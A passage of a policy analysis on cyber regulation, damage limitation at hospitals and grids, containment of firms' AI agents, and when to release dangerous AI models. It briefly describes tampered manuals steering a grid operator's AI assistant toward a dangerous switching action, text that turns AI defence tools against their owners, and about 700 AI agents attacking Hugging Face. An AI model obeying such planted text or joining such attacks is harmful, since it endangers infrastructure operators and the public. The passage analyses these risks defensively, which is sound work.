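A maker that finds a serious flaw itself and decides not to fix it does not have to report the flaw until somebody exploits it. But from December 2027, selling a product with a known exploitable vulnerability will break a specific requirement of the Act. Sistany argues that no law for software makers directly governs the decision not to fix a flaw, because regulators can see an attack but not what a company knows. This understates the Act, though the requirement will be hard to enforce because the evidence will usually be in the company's own records.

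A duty that depends on what a company knows may also encourage it to look for flaws less. BOD 26-04 handles this better than the Act. An agency's time to fix a flaw starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency records it on one of its systems, whichever comes first. Agencies already had to scan their systems and send the results to CISA automatically, so CISA would notice if they stopped looking. Regulators have no independent record of what software makers find. An outside auditor could keep one, but it would be a very sensitive list of unfixed flaws.

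### Removing whole classes of flaw

Software makers can also prevent some kinds of flaw through their choice of programming language. Older languages such as C and C++ leave the programmer to manage the computer's memory. A mistake can let an attacker read or change data that the program should have protected, and sometimes take control of the program. *Memory-safe* languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of these mistakes automatically.

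Google's Android phone software is the best-known large example. Google's Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google said in 2025 that the share had dropped below 20%. The annual number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

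Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, without rewriting all the old code. Most such flaws are in new or recently changed code, and the number in old code falls as people find and fix them. Requiring safer languages only for new code is therefore much cheaper than requiring companies to replace everything. Android also improved its testing and other defences during these years, so the languages may not be the only cause. Safer languages also don't prevent stolen passwords, bad settings or errors in deciding who may see which records.

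*Formal verification* can go further by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as never writing outside its own memory. A computer then checks each step of the proof. Writing these proofs used to be too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its Claude models had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

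Each proof covers only the property and conditions it states. For example, one result rules out crashes from memory errors in test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors. It applies only when the programs run one task at a time and the input is no longer than a set size, and it does not cover other kinds of error or every program that might use the library. A hospital's software supplier could use verified libraries and still write software that fails to check a password.

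Sistany also points out that if the designers wrongly decide that one part of a system can trust another, a proof may confirm only that the program correctly implements their mistake. A company in a hurry could also weaken the stated property until the proof succeeds. Regulators should therefore look at what a maker has proved and under which conditions, not just whether it has a proof. But where a proof applies, it protects users from every flaw of the kind it rules out, including flaws that a future AI model might have found.

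### Where mandates can fail

Organisations can comply with a rule without becoming much safer. A software maker can thoroughly document how it handles flaws and still ship a product with many of them unfixed. In *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026), a security executive asked who would make sure that agencies assess their risks properly instead of ticking boxes, given the cuts to CISA's budget and staff.

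Sistany proposes measuring *release coverage*, the share of confirmed flaws that a company fixes before it ships a product. A company that confirms 200 flaws and fixes 150 has a coverage of 75%. If it scans less, confirms 100 and fixes 90, its coverage rises to 90%, although it has fixed 60 fewer flaws. So the company would also have to publish how thoroughly it searched. Even then, it could reach high coverage by fixing many trivial flaws while leaving a dangerous one unfixed.

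Old equipment is the hardest problem, because nobody can meet a patching deadline if no patch exists. Replacing an unsupported hospital scanner could cost far more than the hospital's security budget. Taking it off the network, as BOD 22-01 required, works if the scanner can do its job without a connection, but otherwise patients may lose a useful machine. The Cyber Resilience Act will help little with old equipment in general, because its main duties do not apply to products placed on the market before December 2027 unless they are substantially modified later.

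Small firms bear a proportionally larger burden, since a company with ten employees needs much the same reporting procedure as one with a thousand. NIS2 exempts most small organisations, which spares them paperwork but can leave a poorly secured clinic connected to a well-defended hospital. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, small makers cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Act does not cover volunteers who share open-source code without selling it, and the foundations that support such projects have lighter duties and face no fines. Companies that find flaws in the volunteers' code while building on it must report them to the volunteers and share any fixes the companies write. This could bring maintainers useful patches, but also more reports than they have time to read.

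Rules can also arrive too late. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, more than five years before its main duties take effect. EU countries had until October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the Commission was still pursuing 19 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. By comparison, open-weight models can catch up with the best closed models in less than a year. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues that assessing a product at one point in time is too slow when attackers often exploit flaws within days. That is a good reason not to rely on a certificate alone, but updates and safer programming languages still protect users after the assessment.

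CISA could move faster with BOD 26-04 because it already had the power to direct federal agencies, but it has no such power over US water utilities. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to states' inspections of water systems. Three states sued, two water industry associations joined them, and the agency withdrew the requirement in October. Rural utilities were reasonably worried about cost, so a new mandate would be easier to defend if it came with money or free help.

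### Liability, insurance and purchasing

Liability can work without a regulator deciding how much security is enough. If the invented water utility had to compensate its customers in full for a breach, it would do best to raise its security spending from $50,000 to $250,000, the best amount for everyone. But if it could pay only $2 million of their $8 million loss before running out of money, it would spend about $123,000. Liability also does little if victims can't prove what went wrong or don't sue.

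A mandate applies whether or not a water utility could afford to compensate victims, and it takes effect before anyone is harmed. But the regulator has to know which measures are worthwhile. If it required a small utility to spend $250,000 on security, most of that money might be better spent on clean water.

Software makers often use licence terms to limit what they owe business customers, sometimes to the price of the product. In 2023 the US National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed a law to stop makers from avoiding all liability, while protecting those that follow good security practices. The EU's new rules on defective products also cover harm caused by missing security updates, but only individuals can claim, so a patient could do so and a hospital could not. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred, a court will presume it was defective.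 The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets such requirements, could therefore make some claims easier to win.

Insurance can influence security sooner, because an insurer can ask about a hospital's defences before it sells a policy and charge more if they are weak. It can also update its questions every year, without waiting for a new law. But an insured hospital has less to lose from an attack, and insurers know little about the flaws that software makers leave unfixed. They also avoid the largest risks. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude catastrophic attacks backed by states. Insurance is therefore more useful against ordinary ransomware than against a catastrophic state-backed attack like NotPetya.

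Large customers can sometimes get results faster than courts or insurers. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government, responded to BOD 26-04 within a week. FedRAMP (2026) requires certified providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. Those that need longer have until 7 March 2027. If they miss that date, they lose their certification and much of their federal business. A single hospital could not impose such terms on its software supplier, but a national health service or a group of hospitals buying together might.

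## Limiting the damage of a successful attack

Safer software and faster patching leave attackers fewer ways into a hospital, but an attacker needs only one that the staff have missed. The harm that follows depends on which machines the attacker can reach, what those machines let them change, and whether the hospital keeps a clean copy of its records elsewhere. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, expects that we will be unable to stop some large AI attacks, but that they are "likely recoverable if we prepare". The respondent compares this preparation to rebuilding in an earthquake zone.

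### Seven measures

An attack does more damage if it spreads to more machines, lasts longer, destroys more data or disrupts more people outside the organisation. The main measures for limiting damage differ in which of these they reduce.

| Measure | What it means in the hospital | What it mainly cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Scanners, office computers and patient records are on different networks with few connections | Spread |
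| Least privilege | Each person, program and AI agent has only the permissions its work requires | Spread, and the data an intruder can steal or destroy |
| Offline backups | Staff keep copies that nobody can change over the network | Data destroyed, duration |
| Rapid isolation | Staff or software disconnect infected machines within minutes | Spread |
| Manual operation | Nurses use paper charts and phone the laboratory | Knock-on effects on patients |
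| Spare equipment | The hospital stores clean laptops and parts that are slow to buy | Duration |
| Rehearsed recovery | Staff practise rebuilding systems in the right order | Duration |

Many of these measures fail without one of the others. Separating networks does little if one administrator's password works on all of them. A backup may be incomplete, or need a password stored on a machine that the attackers have locked, and the hospital will discover this in time only if it has practised restoring from it. The hospital also needs copies from several dates, because if attackers have been inside for a month, yesterday's copy may contain something that lets them back in. If staff cannot work on paper, disconnecting the computers stops the hospital almost as completely as the attackers would have.

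### What preparation is worth to the hospital

Suppose the hospital loses $500,000 for each day all its computers are down, mostly through cancelled operations. Patients and neighbouring hospitals lose another $200,000 a day. Rebuilding every machine costs $2 million. The hospital has a *flat* network, on which every machine can reach every other, so the attackers lock everything, including the only backup, and recovery takes 20 days.

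If the hospital had separated its networks, the attackers would have reached only a quarter of its services. That quarter includes the patient records, which they would have copied before locking. If the hospital had also tested an offline backup, recovery would have taken two days.

| Loss, in millions of dollars | Flat network, 20 days | Separate networks, 20 days | Flat network, 2 days | Separate networks, 2 days |
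|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's interrupted services | 10.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Rebuilding machines | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Recreating lost records | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Patients and other hospitals | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Stolen records | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 19.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 2.95 |

Separation alone cuts the loss by 63%, a two-day recovery alone by 71%, and the two together by 84%. The 71% figure is optimistic, because it assumes a flat network, and rebuilding all of a hospital's systems in two days takes far more people than rebuilding a quarter of them. Neither measure reduces the cost of the stolen records, so that cost rises from 11% of the total loss to 68% when both are used.

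If both measures cost $600,000 a year, they are worth buying when the yearly chance of such an attack is above 3.7%. A hospital that counts only its own losses would buy them only if the chance were at least 4.9%. A subsidy or a requirement would do some good when the chance is between those two figures.

### How Maersk recovered from NotPetya

The shipping company Maersk is the best-known example of a large recovery. When the NotPetya worm struck in 2017, the company's operations centre noticed some offices failing to come online and others suddenly logging off. Adam Banks, then in charge of information security, ordered a shutdown of the whole network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). The shutdown took six to eight hours and came too late for the Copenhagen office, where only eight of 3,492 computers still worked.

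Maersk had backups, but the index to them was on an infected server. It had also lost its working copies of Active Directory, the Windows system that records which accounts exist and what each may do. One copy survived because a 48-hour power cut had taken a server offline in Lagos (in Ghana, according to MLex). A local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk sent the company jet to collect it. Banks estimates that this saved as much as four weeks.

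About 2,000 Maersk staff and 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM then rebuilt the Windows systems from scratch. Maersk's chairman said they reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, which would normally take at least six months, CIO Dive reported. During those ten days, the company coordinated its operations by hand, according to SecurityWeek, and its shipping volume fell by only 20%. Full recovery took three months. Banks put the cost of the attack and the recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue.

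Manual operation probably did the most to limit Maersk's losses, since the company kept moving about 80% of its usual volume almost without computers. The one server survived only by luck, but any company can keep an offline copy of its directory for little more than the price of a disk. Isolating machines helped much less, because the worm spread faster than people could switch them off.

This is one rich company's account of its own success. StrategicRISK reports that some other NotPetya victims were back online after a week, some told the market they did not know when they would fully recover, and some permanently lost information and systems. The worm hit some victims harder than others, so preparation cannot explain all of the differences.

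Much of the damage fell on companies that the worm never infected. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) found in *Pirates without Borders* that disruption to customers made the initial fall in profits four times as large, and that customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Their advice, as MLex summarises it, includes dividing networks into compartments, keeping at least one backup facility offline at any time and having more than one source for every important supply. A hospital, for example, could arrange for a second laboratory to process its blood tests in an emergency.

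### What ransomware victims report

The security company Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries for *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), all from organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Among victims whose data the attackers had encrypted, 66% restored it from backups, up from 54% in 2025, and 48% paid the ransom, according to SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026). At least 14% must therefore have done both, perhaps because their backups were incomplete or the attackers had also threatened to publish stolen data.

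Recovery is usually slower than in the hospital example. Everywan, a technology company that summarised the survey, reports that 55% of victims recovered within a week, including 16% in under a day.

Backups are probably not the main influence on the cost of recovering from ransomware. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026) reports that the share of British victims using backups doubled from 39% to 78%, while the average cost of recovery, excluding ransoms, fell by 42% to $1.49 million. But across all 17 countries, the use of backups also rose, and the average cost increased by 11% to $1.7 million.

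Selection effects make all these comparisons weak. The survey leaves out organisations that stopped an attack before it became an incident, which is where separation and isolation worked best. Organisations with good backups also tend to have more staff and better overall security, so they might have recovered faster anyway. Attackers who manage to destroy the backups have usually got further into the network, so victims without a usable backup may have suffered worse attacks from the start. Sophos surveys different victims each year, and it sells security products.

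A health service could get better evidence on whether drills speed up recovery by paying for them at half of its hospitals, chosen by lottery. A year later, it could time how long every hospital takes to restore one system onto clean machines.

### Physical limits on a US blackout

The losses could be much larger if attackers hit something that every hospital depends on, such as electricity. Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (GovAI, July 2026) estimates that an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That would be around 10,000 times as much disruption as the most disruptive recorded cyberattack on a grid.

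Attackers could try to reach that scale by physically damaging critical equipment. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, so spares matter a great deal. Attackers could also set off a cascading blackout, in which each failure overloads other parts of the grid. Grid operators plan for blackouts by arranging for some power stations to start without outside electricity and then restart the others, so an attacker who wants a week-long blackout has to keep disrupting the restart.

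Van der Merwe finds no single technical problem that makes either approach infeasible. The main obstacle is coordinating many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. Van der Merwe therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for expensive measures aimed only at that scenario. An AI system that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but outside a war they have strong reasons to fear retaliation.

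Attacks that cause $10 billion in damage appear "qualitatively easier", and GovAI thinks they may be a more useful threshold for action. If costs rose in proportion to person-days without power, $10 billion would correspond to 10 million people losing power for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours. In practice, a week-long outage probably costs more than seven separate one-day outages, because food spoils and hospitals run out of generator fuel. In an older Lloyd's scenario, a similar number of people, 93 million, lost power, but the cost exceeded $200 billion. Power Magazine's description of that scenario says some power returned within days, but New York and other areas had intermittent blackouts for weeks.

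Recent attacks have been far smaller. In December 2025 attackers got into several Polish heat and power plants and systems that manage wind and solar power. The security firm Dragos attributed the attack to a Russian state group with medium confidence (Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-affiliated Electrum hackers linked to cyberattack on Polish power grid*). The attackers ruined some equipment and left operators less able to see and control sites remotely, but caused no large outage (Northern Tribe Security's *ELECTRUM (Sandworm / APT44)*, 2026). In July 2026 suspected Iranian hackers took a British power plant offline for four days, again with limited impact (Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). A grid with spare generating capacity can lose one plant without customers noticing.

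Coordination may not remain such a strong barrier, for two reasons. First, AI agents can do some of it themselves. Roughly 700 of them did so when they attacked Hugging Face in July, though they had only one main target. Second, newer energy equipment comes in large numbers of similar units, so one flaw may give access to many sites. Centrii, a company that assesses such risks, estimates that attackers could destabilise the Texas grid by compromising about 1,500 battery units (5.4% of the state's fleet), according to Batteries International. US rules have been slow to deal with this possibility. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the size threshold for applying the full grid security standards was based on an analysis that left out coordinated attacks on many dispersed sites.

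Estimates of how a grid would respond are uncertain too. Carnegie Mellon University researchers warn that many studies use synthetic or outdated models that do not reflect the resilience of real grids, which can make attacks look too easy. But most studies assume the grid is operating normally, and weaknesses often appear when a grid is already under stress.

Restoration plans can reduce the harm from a successful attack. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) discusses *power islands*, parts of a grid that can generate their own electricity and run separately from the rest. An island around a hospital and a waterworks would prevent some of the deadliest effects of a wider blackout, though it would not shorten the blackout.

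### Containing a firm's own AI agents

Organisations are also connecting AI agents to the systems that attackers want to reach. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes a grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals, maintenance records and suppliers' warnings. An attacker could tamper with one of these sources so that the assistant recommends a dangerous but plausible switching action. Staff under time pressure might approve it, and the operator and the supplier might then disagree about who should fix the problem. AI defence systems carry a similar risk. CSIS notes that attackers can use cleverly worded text to turn them against their owners.

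Containing AI agents is usually better than a government cap on how widely firms use AI, because containment limits what a compromised agent can do while preserving more of its useful work. For example, a hospital agent that schedules surgery might be able to read the timetable and suggest changes, but have no access to backups or drug pumps. It should have its own account, so that staff can switch it off without stopping anything else.

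Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, gives a mathematical version of this argument. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (*α*) and how much to spend on security (*d*). The model's other quantities are the AI's capability (*θ*), the firm's readiness to use it (*μ*) and the severity of the loss after a breach (*λ*):

*profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d*

The first two terms are the benefits of AI minus the rising cost of fitting it into more of the firm. The third is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage. Damage rises with capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access. When *λθ* is above 1, the most profitable level of deployment, if it is positive, is:

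*α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)*

Better AI therefore leads the firm to use less of it whenever *θ* is below *λ*. With *μ* and *λ* both set to 4, the best level of deployment falls from 2 to 1 as capability rises from 1 to 4, then returns to 2 at a capability of 9. If the firm restricts each agent's access so that the damage stays at the level for a capability of 1, the best level of deployment instead rises from 2 to 5 to 10 at those three capabilities. At a capability of 4, the restriction raises profit from 0.5 to 12.5, in the model's arbitrary units, before any cost of restricting access.

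In this model, a cap on AI use would reduce both losses and benefits. It could still be justified if a breach would badly hurt outsiders and the firm could not or would not contain its agents, because the firm would then deploy more AI than is best for society.

The model's main assumption may not hold for every firm. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed and only 22% applied access controls consistently. Choi acknowledges that such surveys do not show that more capable systems get wider access. The results do suggest that many firms could contain their agents much better before anyone needs to consider a cap.

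### Requiring a result

A regulator that wants hospitals to recover faster can require particular controls, such as an offline backup, or set a result and let each hospital decide how to achieve it. The second kind of rule might require a hospital to restore its emergency records within 48 hours and lose no more than one day's entries, even if attackers have every administrator's password. Some sectors already have rules close to this.

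| Sector | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, US | The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation SCI | Exchanges must design backup systems to resume trading by the next business day after a wide disruption, and critical systems within two hours |
| Finance, UK | Operational resilience rules, fully in force since March 2025 | Banks must keep important services within limits on disruption that they set themselves, in severe but plausible scenarios |
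| Energy, Great Britain | Electricity System Restoration Standard, due by 31 December 2026 | The system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days |
| Health, US | Proposed rule of January 2025 | Written procedures for restoring certain systems and data within 72 hours |
| Water, US | America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 | Utilities serving more than 3,300 people must assess risks and write emergency plans, with no recovery time |

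A deadline for restoring power could reduce the damage from an attack. If 100 million Americans lost power and operators restored it at the rate the British electricity standard requires, the blackout would total at most 260 million person-days instead of 700 million. At the average cost per person-day in GovAI's scenario, the damage would fall from $100 billion to $37 billion. This assumes that the attackers do not destroy equipment or keep interfering with the restoration.

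Like flexible duties on safeguards, outcome rules can adapt to new threats but are harder to enforce. Serious attacks are rare, so regulators have to rely on drills to judge whether organizations can recover in time. A company may choose an easy scenario for its drill, and a bank that sets its own limits may set lenient ones. A hospital in a hurry could reconnect its systems before removing the intruder, so the rule has to count only clean systems as restored.

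Small clinics may prefer a short list of controls, because they lack the expertise to work out how to meet a 48-hour target. A regulator could require them to keep an offline backup and do one timed restoration a year, and reserve the more demanding outcome rules for large hospitals and the companies that run clinics' computers.

### Does the attacker's model matter?

Damage-limiting measures depend much less on the attacker's model than access controls do, but some depend on it more than others. An attacker can't use any model to change a disk in a locked cupboard or stop a nurse from writing on paper. Separate networks and rapid isolation are less reliable, because a stronger model may find a forgotten connection or finish the attack before anyone reacts. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy network took just over five hours, less time than Maersk needed to switch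 its network off. Hospitals will increasingly need software that can disconnect machines automatically, although a false alarm could then cut off a working ward.

Stolen data is a bigger gap, because a hospital that can restore its records in two days still cannot stop a criminal group from using or publishing the copies it took. According to Everywan, 16% of the victims in Sophos' survey had their data both encrypted and stolen. The hospital has to reduce what attackers can take. It can delete records it no longer needs, keep the most sensitive ones on a separate network and limit how many files one account can open in an hour. These limits also apply to a compromised AI agent, which might otherwise copy every record it has permission to read.

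Recovery plans can also fail when many organisations need help at once. Suppose ten hospitals rely on the same specialist team, which needs two days to restore each of them. If attackers hit all ten together, the last hospital waits 20 days and the average wait is 11, although each hospital's two-day plan would have worked if it had been hit alone. Maersk could bring in 10,000 outsiders, but when Banks called Microsoft's chief executive, he was told that his was not the first such call that day. A worse worm could leave thousands of companies competing for the same people.

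Smaller coordinated attacks are already happening. LevelBlue reports that from 27 July 2026 attackers changed passwords and network settings on control equipment at water utilities in at least seven US states, and that some utilities lost monitoring or control. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds that US agencies need to coordinate better even in smaller incidents, and proposes a dedicated operations centre with a stronger lead agency. Utilities also need enough trained staff and spare controllers to start recovering on their own, because a national centre cannot send staff to hundreds of pumping stations in a day.

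Such preparation costs money every year and may never be needed. Separate networks also slow down ordinary work, and doctors who cannot open a scan in an emergency will look for ways round the barrier unless the hospital gives them a quick, recorded override. The case for spending is strongest where an attack could do the most damage. Centrii estimates that bringing Texas's grid batteries up to a recognised security standard would cost $800 million to $2.8 billion, and that a coordinated attack would cause $12 billion to $65 billion in damage. With the highest cost and the lowest damage, the work would pay for itself only if it prevented an attack that otherwise had at least a 23% chance of happening during the equipment's life. With the lowest cost and the highest damage, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. Centrii sells cyber risk assessments to energy companies, so an independent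 estimate would be a better basis for a mandate.

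## When delaying a release helps and when speeding it up helps

A hospital can take years to separate its networks, and a utility may need as long to replace its old controllers. Delaying the release of a dangerous AI model gives them some of that time. But it also keeps the model from people who would use it to find and fix flaws, so a delay can leave hospitals and utilities less safe if attackers already have a comparable model.

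### The net-benefit test

Releasing a model is worthwhile if it benefits defenders and other users more than it increases harm from attackers. This comparison should count only capabilities that each group would otherwise lack. A criminal group that already runs an open-weight model gains little from a new one that is no better, while a hospital's software supplier may gain a lot from the same release if it has had nothing comparable.

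*net benefit = value added for defenders and other users − harm added by attackers*

A substitute for a restricted model has to suit the task, because a model that finds flaws well may be poor at breaking into a network or working out what an intruder did. The substitute can also come from another closed developer. On 30 April 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI published comparable scores for a second company's model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites this result in arguing that restricting one model gains time against particular exploits in particular products but gives less protection overall.

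One reply is that most attackers lack the expertise to build the software that gets such results from weaker models, so restrictions still hold them back. The paper answers that states and organised criminals have that expertise, and that anyone can use the software once somebody publishes it. Both can be right, which is a reason to apply the test to each group of attackers separately.

### The older question of when to disclose a flaw

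Software companies have long faced a similar question about how long to keep a newly found flaw secret. In a 2008 model by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, a coordinator decides when to publish the flaw, and the software's maker decides when to issue a patch. Publishing at once exposes every user, but waiting indefinitely lets the maker put off the work while attackers may find the flaw on their own. The best deadline is long enough for the maker to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry. The industry settled on a deadline of about 90 days.

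*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this to work. Attackers must not know about the flaw yet, the maker must be able to patch it before attackers find it, and users must have time to install the patch before attackers use it to build an exploit. AI makes all three harder to meet, so the paper looks at the earlier decision of when to give each side the AI model.

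The comparison is useful but imperfect. A single flaw is usually in one maker's product, and the deadline puts pressure on that maker, who can fix it. A model can find thousands of flaws in many makers' products and keep finding them in future software. A planned release date also puts pressure on organisations that did not get early access and can do little to prepare.

### Four policies and three groups

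Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies the net-benefit test to a choice between four policies.

| Policy | Who gets the model | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Users the provider admits | The provider can monitor use and withdraw the model | Many defenders may be left out |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders, then everyone as open weights | Defenders may get a head start | The head start is wasted if they act too slowly |
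| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone at once | Many more defenders can take part | Skilled users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model |
| Open weights with few restrictions | Everyone at once | Legitimate work meets the least interference | Nothing deters casual misuse, and nobody can recall the model |

A hosted model that anyone can pay to use, such as Anthropic's Fable 5, fits best under controlled access, because the provider can still withdraw it. But it reaches far more people than Commey assumes for that policy.

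The analysis divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if a developer withholds its model. They might steal the weights, buy resold access or wait for a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers have few such options, and their number grows when powerful models are easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and maintainers who protect software and networks.

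Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate of λS a year and defenders at a rate of λD. Both rates are constant, so a group that has not yet found a substitute is always equally likely to find one in the next month, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline sets λS at 0.95 and λD at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The rates for separate routes to a substitute add up, so theft at 0.10 a year, resold access at 0.35 and foreign releases at 0.50 would together give 0.95.

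### Why withholding can favour attackers

To compare the groups, Commey adds up each group's future access to the capability and gives later access less weight. With a discount rate of ρ, access *t* years from now counts for e^(−ρt) as much as access today. A group that finds a substitute after *T* years and then keeps it has total discounted access of e^(−ρT)/ρ. For a constant rate λ, the average value of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ), so:

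*discounted access under restriction = (1/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)*

Immediate release would give the group full access of 1/ρ, so λ/(λ + ρ) is the share of full access that the group gets even if the developer withholds the model. This share rises with λ, so restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders whenever λS is greater than λD. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 73% of full access and defenders get 67%.

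A policymaker may care more about a particular date. The probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years of restriction is e^(−λt), a gap that an immediate release would have filled. At one year, the probability is 39% for sophisticated adversaries, 50% for defenders and close to 100% for opportunistic attackers.

Release adds more capability to defenders in this case, but it can still do more harm than good. In an invented example, defenders using the model would prevent $100 million of losses a year, while sophisticated adversaries using it would cause $100 million and opportunistic attackers another $30 million.

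| Group | Yearly effect if the whole group has the model | Chance of lacking it after a year of restriction | Effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | +$100 million | 50% | +$50 million |
| Sophisticated adversaries | −$100 million | 39% | −$39 million |
| Opportunistic attackers | −$30 million | About 100% | −$30 million |
| Total | | | −$19 million |

If opportunistic attackers would cause only $5 million of harm, release would instead bring a net gain of $6 million. The result also changes if one side makes better use of the model. Commey gives a case in which adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds more to the adversaries' capability than to the defenders' because the model is five times as useful to adversaries.

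Commey also works out how fast adversaries must find substitutes before broad release becomes better than control. This part of the analysis assumes that harm rises in proportion to capability. Suppose first that adversaries could never find a substitute, and let θ be the net loss from release as a share of all the harm they could do with the model. The threshold is then:

*λS at which the two policies are equal = ρ × θ/(1 − θ)*

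With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 50%, release is better if λS is above 0.35, meaning that sophisticated adversaries would take less than 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. With θ at 75%, the threshold rises to 1.05, or an average of about 0.95 years, so adversaries who take 1.05 years are slightly too slow for release to be better. If θ is above 100%, opportunistic misuse and permanent losses outweigh the benefits of release however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If θ is below zero, release is better even if they never find one.

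### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window gives a head start only if the selected defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window ends. Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years. The chance that they finish around time *t*, while adversaries still have no substitute, is proportional to μe^(−μt) × e^(−λS·t). Adding this up from the start of the window to its end gives:

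*chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))*

The first part is the chance that defenders beat adversaries if the window never ends. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window ends. The table uses Commey's λS of 0.95. The values of μ are illustrative, since nobody has measured this rate. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.50.

| Deployment rate μ | Average time to deploy | Length of window | Chance of a head start |
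|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a year | 6 months | 4 months | 42% |
| 2 a year | 6 months | 8 months | 58% |
| 2 a year | 6 months | No end | 68% |
| 6 a year | 2 months | 4 months | 78% |

Doubling the window adds 16 percentage points, while tripling the speed of deployment adds 36. This supports the respondents to GovAI's survey who thought four months was too short, but it also suggests that funding the testing and installation of patches can help more than adding months. A rate of 6 may be optimistic, because it implies a median of 42 days for the whole process, and organisations in Verizon's data took about that long just to patch the exploited flaws they did fix.

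The formula describes one typical deployment. If the selected defenders look after only half of the exposed systems and have a 78% chance of success, they protect 39% of all exposed systems on average. The formula also leaves out patches that don't work and early users who leak the model.

The constant rate is less realistic for adversaries waiting for an open-weight model. According to AISI, such models have recently matched closed ones after four to seven months, so a substitute from that source is unlikely in the first weeks and much more likely later. If no substitute appears for four months, defenders with a μ of 2 have a 49% chance of finishing, compared with 42% in the table. If one appears after five and a half months, an eight-month window gives the same defenders a 60% chance, but the last two and a half months add nothing. Commey warns, however, that the lag between releases is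 not the same as the time an attacker needs to get a substitute and use it.

### Which policy wins under different assumptions

In Commey's baseline, the defender-first window ranks best, slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then open weights with few restrictions. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey advises against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the analysis allowed.

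Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards performed best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. For example, controlled access performed best in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones.

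The case for control depended more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on the speed of substitution. Controlled access won in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Across the range of substitution speeds, its share fell only from 25.3% to 12.9%. Assumptions about the wider benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, also made a large difference. An argument for release that shows only that foreign states will soon have a similar model therefore leaves out factors that strongly affect the result.

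### A race between patch and exploit

Landolt and colleagues study the defender-first window as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond. An AI company first chooses how many weeks defenders will have its new model before attackers get it. A defender and an attacker then race over one to three flaws for up to 48 weeks. Each week, each side can try one step on one flaw.

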